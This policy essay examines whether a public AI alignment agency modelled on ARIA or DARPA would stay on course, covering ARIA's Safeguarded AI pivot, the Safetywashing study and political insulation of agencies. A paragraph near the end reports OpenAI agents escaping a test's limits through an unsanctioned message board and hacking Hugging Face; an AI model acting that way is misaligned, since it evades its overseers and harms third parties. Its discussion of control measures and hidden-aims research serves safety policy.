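ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act can also hide pressure from ministers. If a minister privately urged ARIA's chair to move money from alignment to AI hardware, nobody could use the Act to obtain ARIA's record of the conversation. The department might have its own record, but it can often withhold policy discussions. An alignment agency would need to keep some things private, such as methods for removing a model's safeguards, but the Act already allows public bodies to withhold information to protect national security. Making the agency subject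 to the Act would take up some staff time, but it would also make private interference riskier for ministers.

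## Can alignment research drift toward capability without any order from above?

Alignment research can drift toward capability without an order from anyone, because many alignment methods also make AI systems more useful. This gives researchers ordinary reasons to put more effort into the work that makes systems useful. ARIA's main AI safety programme changed course in 2025 and 2026, apparently on the judgement of a few people inside the agency. It mostly moved toward cybersecurity, but parts of the change could also help AI companies build more capable models.

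### Results that serve both ends

Training from human feedback is the best-known example. People compare two answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. In 2017 Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that this method could give an AI system a goal that nobody knew how to write as a formula. With about 900 human judgements, they taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. The researchers saw the work as safety research, since a system with a badly specified goal may do something its designers never wanted.

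In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models, which had learned to predict text but often ignored instructions. People preferred the answers of a small model trained on feedback to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. Human feedback made models easier to direct and better at refusing dangerous requests, but it also helped turn them into a product, and the investment that followed paid for more capable models.

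The method has both effects partly because people prefer answers that are correct and well written, as well as answers that do what they asked. A developer who trains a model for people's approval is therefore partly training it for ability.

Machine-checked proof, the technique behind HACMS, can also serve both safety and capability. An engineer states a property that a program must have, and a small, simple program called a proof checker tests every step of a proof that the program has it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, explains that this helps safety because the checker works the same way however someone found the proof. People can then use code from an AI system they don't trust, if the code comes with a valid proof of the right property.

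But an AI company can also use the checker to train a model, by giving it thousands of statements to prove and rewarding it whenever the checker accepts a proof. This reward is much harder to cheat than one based on ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case, while a model can learn to pass tests with code that fails in cases they don't cover. A model trained this way should get better at proofs, and perhaps at mathematics and programming more generally.

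### How far do safety tests measure capability?

If a safety test mostly measures general ability, researchers can make progress on it without making anything safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how often this happens. Many of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

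The researchers first gave 26 chat models a capability score. They tested each model on 12 standard benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single scale on which the models differed most. That scale accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then gave the same models a range of safety tests and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% would mean that the more capable model always did better on the safety test, and −100% that it always did worse.

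| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages; researchers use it to study how people can supervise AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people equally when making decisions | 33.2% |
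| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts meant to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The first four safety tests correlated with capability at least that strongly, so a company could expect to improve on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests they examined have this problem. More capable models were more sycophantic, however, so a company could not count on larger models to reduce sycophancy.

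The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with the chat models' accuracy, while the root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. A funder that used the Brier score to compare models could think it was rewarding good calibration when it was mostly rewarding correct answers.

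Ren and colleagues also describe scalable oversight, a field that seems to have drifted in this way. It began as the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Its researchers often used tests that closely track capability, and people increasingly applied the term to methods for improving models at mathematics. Something similar happened in research on whether image-recognition systems can cope with corrupted pictures. Early researchers used measures that adjusted for a system's general ability, but later work moved away from them.

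The study has several weaknesses as evidence about alignment research today. Its models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. It included only 26 chat models, some of them versions from the same families. All 26 had been trained to follow instructions, so comparing them cannot show how much that training contributed. The researchers partly addressed this by testing models without that training, and some of the best of those beat many chat models on MT-Bench. The study did not cover research on models' internal workings, because that research had no well-established tests.

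Ren and colleagues' boldest conclusion, that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for choosing research, seems too strong. Their numbers are good evidence that popular tests, such as MT-Bench, measure alignment poorly. They are much weaker evidence that alignment research is capability research under another name, since none of these tests would reveal whether a model hides its aims from the people checking it. The researchers themselves accept that current alignment tests would miss dangerous unusual cases, if such cases exist.

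### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years for work on a harder problem than scoring well on tests. David Dalrymple, the programme director, thought that tests gave too little assurance because nobody can try every situation an AI system might meet. He wanted a proof that covered a range of situations at once.

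Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, called the proposed safeguard a "gatekeeper". For an AI system that runs an electricity grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. Experts, with help from advanced AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what counts as harm.
2. Developers train an AI system to run the grid.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the risk of harm stays below an agreed limit in every situation the mathematical model covers.
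4. A proof checker tests the result, and the operator uses the system only if the proof is valid.

One of his sample limits was that the system must have a less than one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The guarantee would be only as good as the model of the grid, so people would have to review that model carefully.

Dalrymple hoped that countries and companies would eventually agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such limits, until the worst danger had passed. He thought this might work if it took less than 15 years and still delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. The plan therefore had a commercial side from the beginning. He wanted to show at least one application worth billions of pounds, because nobody would accept the limits if they made AI useless.

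ARIA would publish the mathematical tools for anyone to use but keep the machine-learning work secret. Dalrymple warned that this work, if successful, would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce the risk of accidents. A method that makes an AI system reliably meet any specification would also make it meet a harmful one.

This worry shaped the terms of the machine-learning stage. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), published that June, offered £18 million to a single British non-profit. Companies and universities could not host the work themselves, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do it. The winner needed excellent security, at least £3.6 million from other funders and a board whose only mission was to make sure the technology served humanity. Applicants could spend up to 40 pages on questions about the organisation and only ten on the technical questions. ARIA also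 asked how they would make features such as non-profit status "as far as possible, immutable".

### Four people and an £18 million decision

Applications closed on 1 October 2025, but ARIA never chose a winner. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA's interview with Dalrymple published on 28 November, reports that he had told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select nobody. AI was improving faster than he had expected, and he thought commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for.

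The technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed. They then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who said, "Great, let's do it." The interview does not mention anyone else taking part in the decision or say whether the board discussed it.

The protections in the June call would have bound the new non-profit but not ARIA. A team could have designed a board that nobody could divert from its mission and still lost the project before it began. ARIA would probably regard the speed of the decision as a success, since managers who can quickly stop work they no longer believe in are central to its model.

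Over the following months, ARIA dropped a planned funding round for uses such as electricity grids and turned the programme's applications work toward cybersecurity. By the end of April 2026, Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. Ammann published a new plan in May.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. The first is the speed of AI progress, which led ARIA to move the £18 million into an open-source toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof. The second is that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA gave a related reason for dropping the work on grids: the programme had wrongly assumed that companies might not make risky AI openly available.

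The first big application of the new plan is software security. The May call offered £20 million for teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, spending six weeks building, one week under attack by a separate team of hackers and one week reviewing the results. ARIA is now backing eight such projects with £22 million, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. They range from protecting code on Android phones to containing AI agents. The programme has also moved from a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

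### Sensible adaptation or a change of purpose?

There is a good case that ARIA adapted sensibly. If commercial models were going to acquire the necessary skills anyway, a new non-profit with £18 million would have added little. Proofs also took much less work to produce than before. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann points out that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small operating-system core used in HACMS, took about 27 person-years. In a 2025 test, ordinary AI models produced verified code for 27% to 82% of tasks, depending on the programming language, and AI has improved a lot since then.

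The need for secure software had also become more urgent. Ammann describes AI models finding serious flaws that had survived decades of expert checking, including one 27 years old. Software without such flaws would be harder for a criminal, a hostile state or an AI system acting on its own to attack. Resilience was not a new aim, since Dalrymple's original plan had included protecting society from "rogue AIs".

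The change looks worse next to the main aim of the 2024 plan, which was to let powerful AI act only within proven limits. The new plan largely gives up on a general agreement to impose those limits, and aims to let organisations use AI where they currently need a person to supervise every step. That could be very useful, and each use might be safer than it would otherwise be. But a proof about a program does not show what the AI system that wrote it will do next, or whether it has aims its developers don't know about.

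Ammann acknowledges part of this problem. How much AI can help her programme depends on how well alignment methods keep working as AI advances, and she lists that as an unanswered question. The programme therefore relies on others to make progress on alignment.

The toolkit could also speed up capability research. Dalrymple said AI companies were eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on, and could use ARIA's open tools to "advance formal reasoning capabilities". He considered this a "win-win", because models better at proofs would make the tools more valuable. That may be right if companies use those models mainly to check and secure software. But ARIA cannot make them do so, and the same models may also be better at other technical work, including building the next generation of AI.

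The programme seems to have moved away from its original purpose, but the change is not simply one from safety to capability. The stage that ARIA cancelled was machine-learning research whose results Dalrymple thought too dangerous to publish. The tools that companies may now train on were always going to be public. Most of the new money for applications is going to security, which protects people from some dangers of AI but does not align the AI systems themselves.

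ARIA has not attributed the change to ministers in any of its own accounts. The new focus suits a government that had already narrowed AISI's public remit to security, so ministers would have had little reason to object. It also resembles the work Kathleen Fisher led at DARPA before she became ARIA's chief executive. Her appointment may have made cybersecurity a more natural choice. But Gur had approved the cancellation before she took over, and Dalrymple was already considering a formally verified firewall.

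### Why researchers might drift

The incentives behind this drift are mostly respectable. Researchers want to show progress, and capability is easier to measure than alignment. A capability team can report that its model solved 20% more problems, while a team looking for a model's hidden aims may spend two years learning that its method doesn't work, or find none and not know whether the model had any. Frequent reviews like those in ARIA's cybersecurity projects would make such work harder to defend.

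Short appointments add to the pressure. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that programme directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and have to show progress within that time. The article presents the handover from Dalrymple to Ammann as an example of the model working. But a new director can drop a difficult problem just as the previous director's work was about to become useful.

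Like programme directors, researchers may favour work that a future employer in the AI industry would want. Many alignment experiments also need access to advanced models, which AI companies control. Researchers can notice which projects a company likes to support even if it demands nothing in return.

ARIA's cybersecurity call judges teams partly on whether they can get their work into large-scale use. In alignment research, the same criterion would favour work that AI companies were already willing to adopt.

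Calling work safety research can hide the resulting drift. Ren and colleagues argue that people tend to accept work as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher. They also think companies use safety claims for public relations, and applicants describe capability work as safety to attract grants. The study offers little direct evidence of these motives, but a large public fund for alignment would give applicants a reason to call their work alignment research.

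### Testing whether a project helps safety more than capability

A funder could require every project to explain why it should improve safety more than capability, compared with what would probably happen without it. For a new training method, researchers could measure a model's safety and general ability before and after applying the method, then compare the result with a larger model trained without it. If the larger model was just as safe, the method might still save money, but it would be a weak candidate for public alignment funding.

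Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who creates a safety test report how closely its scores correlate with capability. They doubt that requiring researchers to compare methods on the same model would be enough, because researchers tend to ignore such rules once a test becomes popular. They prefer tests that exclude general ability by design, as the better measure of calibration does. But a low correlation does not prove that a test is good, because random scores would not correlate with capability either.

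ARIA's 2025 call already included part of this idea. Applicants had to measure what existing tools could do, then predict how their own work and general AI progress would each improve the results. This comparison can weaken the case for safety research as well as strengthen it. Dalrymple stopped the machine-learning stage largely because he expected general progress to deliver much of what he wanted.

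The test is hard to apply to research with no agreed measure, such as theory or attempts to understand a model's internal workings. A better understanding of how a model reasons might help people catch deception, and might also show engineers how to improve its reasoning. Nobody can put reliable numbers on either effect when the project begins. A funder that insisted on numbers would push researchers back toward subjects that are easy to measure.

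Judging whether a method helps safety more than capability is also difficult because the answer can change over time. In 2017, a funder might well have decided that training from human feedback met this standard, since it addressed a real safety problem and had no important commercial use. By late 2022, that decision would have been much harder to defend. Refusing to fund the method in 2017 could have delayed both chatbots and a good deal of later alignment research, and people still disagree about whether the delay would have been worthwhile.

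Whether research helps safety or capability can also depend on how other people use the results. ARIA's toolkit helps safety when an engineer uses it to check the software that runs a water system, and capability when a company uses it to train a model. Keeping the toolkit private would limit both uses. Wider use of AI can also cancel out a safety gain. If a guarantee halved the risk from each AI system but led companies to use four times as many systems, the total risk would double.

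Somebody other than the project's managers should probably apply the test, since ARPA's managers disqualified none of their own projects under the Mansfield Amendment. Independent researchers could do it on the same terms as ARIA's climate-cooling committee, whose members can criticise projects in public but not stop them. They would need a clear statement of the project's purpose, written before it started. Dalrymple published one in 2024, including his reasons for keeping the riskiest work secret. Without it, outsiders would find it much harder to see how far the programme has moved from its original purpose.

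## Would an agency built like ARIA or DARPA keep an alignment programme on course?

An agency built like ARIA or DARPA probably would not keep an alignment programme on course if a determined government wanted to change it. ARIA's design would stop ministers from picking projects, but they could replace its board and have a new agenda in place within two or three years. DARPA's design would do even less to protect the agency's leaders, though Congress could defend the budget if enough members cared. Extra safeguards could make redirection slower and more public, but each has weaknesses, and there are good reasons to keep redirection possible.

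### A new government and £200 million a year

Suppose Britain creates an alignment agency with £200 million a year and copies ARIA's law and framework document. The founders announce that it will work on alignment, but the law lets it fund any science. Three years later, a new government plans to keep the agency's name and budget but spend the money on building Britain's own advanced AI models. Suppose an American administration plans the same for an agency of similar size built like DARPA, inside a department whose secretary can replace the director.

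Neither government would need to change the law to move the agency from alignment research to training powerful models. Such training is scientific research, and neither design limits the agency to alignment. If the law did prevent this, a British government with a majority could usually change it, while an American president would need both chambers of Congress to agree.

The British minister could instead make it a condition of next year's grant that £150 million go to computers and model training. The agency might be reluctant to challenge its main funder in court. If it could end research contracts on 60 days' notice, as ARIA can, alignment teams at universities would have about two months of protection. In the United States, Congress could set aside a sum for alignment in the agency's appropriation. If Congress gave the agency one sum for all its work, as it does with ARPA-E, the director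 could move money away from alignment without asking Congress.

A government could probably change the programme's course through appointments alone. The minister could dismiss the British agency's chair and other non-executives on any grounds, and their replacements would form a majority of the board. The new board could negotiate the chief executive's departure or wait for the term to end. If programme directors served staggered three-year terms, a new chief executive would have chosen about two-thirds of them after two years. The American secretary could replace the director in a day and skip most of these steps.

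ARIA's design is strongest against direct orders, because the minister has no general power to tell the agency what to fund. But a minister who considered national AI capability "expedient" for national security could issue a binding direction and keep it secret. DARPA's director would have to follow even ordinary instructions from the defense secretary, although members of Congress might find out about them at a hearing.

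A British prime minister could also hand the agency to an industrial ministry within days, as Burnham did with ARIA. An American president would find that harder. Presidents could once reorganise the government by sending Congress a plan that took effect unless Congress blocked it. That power lapsed after a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, according to *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004). Moving the agency to another department would therefore normally take a new law, although the secretary could still change whom the director reports to.

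If the new government also paid for a national AI laboratory, that laboratory would become an obvious customer for the agency's results. DARPA's practice of refusing users' money at the start of a programme would slow this a little. But managers in both agencies would still need somebody to take over their work, and the customer with the most money would want more capable models. Some researchers would propose capability work before anyone asked them to.

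| Route | ARIA's design | DARPA's design |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the law | Does nothing, since the law already allows capability research | Does nothing, for the same reason |
| Money | Does little to stop it; yearly accounts expose large shifts | Slows it if Congress sets aside a sum for alignment |
| Appointments | Slows it by a year or more | Does nothing |
| Direct orders | Blocks ordinary orders, but not national-security directions | Does nothing to stop them; Congress may expose them |
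| Moving the agency | Does nothing | Slows a move to another department, but not a new reporting line |
| Pressure from users | Does nothing | Slows it slightly |
| Researchers' own choices | Exposes some drift, because each programme has a published thesis | Exposes some drift through published calls for proposals |

In either country, the government could most easily redirect the agency's research by replacing its leaders and letting the new ones change the programmes. This would be legal, and much of it would look like ordinary management.

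### Public alignment programmes since 2025

Actual public programmes have less protection than the imaginary British agency. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 as a £15 million fund. In the project's guidance, AISI asked for research on how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). That is an average of about £450,000 per project.

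*The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists 16 funders. The public funders include ARIA, UKRI and government institutes in Canada and Australia. The companies include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and the other funders are mainly philanthropic funds and investors.

Neither the Alignment Project nor the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own statute. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes ordinary grant agreements. AISI normally pays researchers monthly, after they have done the work and reported on their milestones. This protects public money but leaves few teams with funds to continue after a cut. The guidance does not commit AISI to future funding rounds or limit a minister's power to change the fund's purpose.

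In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer. AISI now says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason, and nothing public links the change to AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in July. If the promise had been made in law, the government would have had to explain the change.

Ministers once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, Radmore reports in *Government responds on governance of AI*. In 2026 a peer went further and asked for AISI to have a legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models, according to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence*. That power would make companies take AISI's findings more seriously, but it would not stop a minister from changing what its researchers study.

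Nobody seems to have made a prominent proposal in 2025 or 2026 for a separate "ARPA for AI safety" in either country. The nearest American equivalent is AI Forge, which the administration's AI Action Plan called for in July 2025 and which DARPA and the National Science Foundation developed with CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges in interpretability (understanding how AI systems reach their decisions), control and resistance to attack. One aim is to prepare for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", which almost any definition of alignment research would include.

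However, the programme's official purpose is national security. DARPA (2026) writes in its roadmap that focusing on security and reliability helps steer AI researchers toward capabilities that are also vital for national security. The agency will revisit the challenges every six months, and in a notice to universities it offered $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to one year (DARPA, 2026). A new administration could therefore replace the whole agenda in about 18 months by letting projects finish. By August 2026, the programme's forum had 129 member institutions but no active projects, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*.

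Some alignment researchers welcome military funding anyway. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the programme's work crucial to getting alignment research into government and military systems. *AICRAFT*, a LessWrong post about another DARPA-funded programme, argues that the Pentagon will build AI whether or not alignment researchers help, so a boycott would only make its systems worse. It adds that the armed forces cannot use systems that pursue hidden objectives. That is a good reason to expect the Pentagon to fund some work on hidden objectives, but it gives the Pentagon much less reason to publish the results or to care about systems it does not use.

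The House bill to give CAISI a legal basis shows that a statute can give an agency the wrong purpose. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the centre "to ensure continued United States leadership" in AI research, development and evaluation. If the bill passed, an official who wanted the centre to promote American AI could cite that purpose. An amended version (House Science Committee, 2026) provides for a possible study of making the centre an agency of the Commerce Department, with recommendations on its authority and funding.

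### How long do insulated agencies last?

The best-known data on political insulation come from Lewis, who studied 423 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period, 59% had closed or undergone a major reorganisation. The risk was 65% higher when a different party held the White House than when the agency began.

Agencies with more protection from the president lasted longer. Lewis estimated that an agency exempt from the normal White House budget review had almost a 60% chance of surviving for fifty years, compared with 20% for others. Agencies whose leaders served fixed terms had about a 35% chance, compared with about 25% for those whose leaders did not. Creating an agency by statute rather than by executive action added 20 to 30 percentage points to its chance. These are estimates from a model, because very few of the agencies were created early enough to be tracked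 for fifty years.

These figures are weak evidence of whether an alignment agency would keep its purpose. Lewis excluded research institutions, and he did not count a new name or a transfer to another department as an ending. He measured whether an agency's structure lasted, not whether its work stayed the same, so the imaginary agency could spend all its money on capability and still count as a survivor. Lewis thinks insulated agencies last because their policies stay closer to what Congress wants, but he had to assume this because he had no measure of their policies.

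British evidence is more encouraging about survival. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) examined 723 public bodies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. A change of party in government did not raise their risk of closure, even though a new majority could have abolished most of them. Executive bodies outside ministries, which ARIA resembles, lasted longer than others. Governments may have kept such bodies because closing them would have damaged their own credibility. But this study also measured closure, not how often ministers changed what the bodies did.

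### A narrow purpose and public orders

A law could restrict the agency to funding research whose main purpose is to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, or to check whether they do. The new government in the example would then need another Act to get the agency to fund model-building, unless the agency was willing to describe that work as alignment.

The Food Standards Agency is a useful British precedent. It opened in 2000, after a decade of food scares, to take food safety away from a ministry that also had to promote farming. That split resembles separating alignment from the promotion of AI. Greasley and Hanretty describe how the agency showed its independence early on by refusing to back ministers' claims about the health benefits of organic food. After the 2010 election, the new government reportedly considered abolishing it. The agency survived and kept food safety, but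 ministers took back its work on labelling and on whether food was what it was sold as. Companies were later found to have sold horse meat as beef, and the National Audit Office linked the scandal to these changes.

A purpose clause therefore seems able to protect an agency's core work better than work that only arguably fits the purpose. The agency's staff could also stretch the definition, as ARPA's managers may have done under the Mansfield Amendment, so outside researchers would need to check how staff applied it.

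A second clause could require ministers to publish any direction they gave. The US Impoundment Control Act already requires a special message to Congress when funds are withheld, but Congress received none when officials held back ARPA-E's money in 2017. A British minister could avoid the rule by telephoning the chair. The rule would still help if it covered informal requests and required the chair to record them. Secret details could go to the Intelligence and Security Committee, as Onwurah proposed for ARIA.

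### Money from somewhere else

An endowment would protect the agency from yearly budget decisions. To provide £200 million a year indefinitely, it would need about £5 billion, assuming a return of 4% after inflation. That is about four times ARIA's planned budget for the four years to 2030. A fund meant to last ten years would need up to £2 billion. Few finance ministers would agree to either, and a later Parliament could take back any unspent money.

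A levy on AI companies would cost the Treasury less. Britain funded an Apple and Pear Research Council through a similar levy on fruit growers. The council began in 1989 and closed in 2003, after its industry had shrunk and a review had criticised its performance. It funded research close to the market, probably because growers were paying. AI companies would probably also want research they could use soon, and they have far more influence over governments than fruit growers do.

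A more modest option is to give the agency money that stays available for several years, as ARPA-E's already does. This would help the agency through a delay or a bad year, but a new director could spend the money on something else.

Having several funders could protect the research if one of them changed its mind, and the Alignment Project shows that governments, companies and charities will pay into the same fund. Canada contributed $1 million for four projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). But AISI runs the project, and having 15 other funders did not guarantee a second round. Each funder may also score proposals by its own criteria, and OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money. A stronger version would have a separate legal body and cap the share of the money that any one country or company could provide. It would also be slower, because the funders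 would have to agree on what counts as alignment.

### Leaders who are hard to dismiss

In the example, the new government can most easily redirect the agency through appointments. Protecting the agency's leaders from dismissal could limit this, but such protection has become much harder to provide in the United States. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without good cause, overturning a precedent from 1935.

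The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that the commission exercises such power when it issues binding regulations, judges cases and sues companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of other agencies now look precarious. The same day, the Court upheld the protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the Fed ruling as narrow, concerning an official who had no chance to argue her case.

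An alignment agency that only awarded grants could argue that it does none of the things the Court listed. This argument might succeed, because the Court did not define the limits of executive power. But even before the ruling, the Court's main exception covered expert bodies led by several people, and DARPA has one director, so it would be unwise to build an American agency that depends on winning this argument.

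Congress could still require the Senate to confirm the director, or create a board that must approve any change to the agency's purpose by a large majority. Such rules would slow the agency. They should not apply to ending individual projects.

Britain has no such constitutional obstacle. Parliament could let ministers dismiss the chair only for misconduct or inability to do the job, and could give the board's members terms that end in different years. A frustrated government might then try to close the agency instead. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* traces every Swedish government agency between 1960 and 2014, all of which had heads on fixed terms. Agencies were considerably more likely to close when an ideological opponent of the government had appointed the head. Protecting the chair would work best if the law also made the agency hard to close.

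### The case against insulation

Voters are entitled to change their minds about how public money is spent. The new government in the example may have won an election on a promise to build British AI, perhaps because it feared depending on foreign companies for something as important as electricity. It might also be right, since a country with its own advanced models could study them without a company's permission, which would help alignment research too. It is hard to see why the earlier election won by the agency's founders should count for more than the new government's.

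Chief Justice John Roberts made the constitutional version of this argument in *Slaughter*, writing that officials must be removable to stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). Politicians also tend to like agencies insulated from political control less once they are in charge. As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways, because transport "should be no political football". As president, according to Lewis, he found transport policy incoherent and wanted a single department he could direct.

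Protecting an agency can also prolong its mistakes. Carpenter and Lewis point out in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that creating an agency is risky, because its staff may ignore what politicians wanted or do the job badly, and that agencies are hard to close. Insulation makes closing them harder. Alignment researchers disagree about which methods will work, and a small group of founders could easily choose the wrong ones. ARIA dropped major parts of its Safeguarded AI plan within two years because AI had improved faster than expected. A law requiring it to continue that work might have wasted millions of pounds.

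A narrow purpose clause could go out of date just as quickly. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. A clause written a few years earlier might have covered only whether a single system does what its user intends, which would have excluded research on groups of systems that cooperate against their developers. It might also have banned useful experiments, such as training a model to hide its aims so that researchers can practise catching it. But a clause broad enough to allow all useful research would probably allow a lot of capability research as well.

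Parliament could review the clause's wording every five years, but this would have the same drawback as the renewable missions that Chapman and Fox proposed for ARIA. A hostile government would at least have to rewrite the clause in public and win a vote.

These objections are strong against rules that would make redirection impossible, but much weaker against rules that would make it public, because voters cannot judge a change of priorities they don't know about. The new government should be able to redirect the £200 million agency toward capability research, but only through an Act of Parliament, not merely by appointing a new chair.
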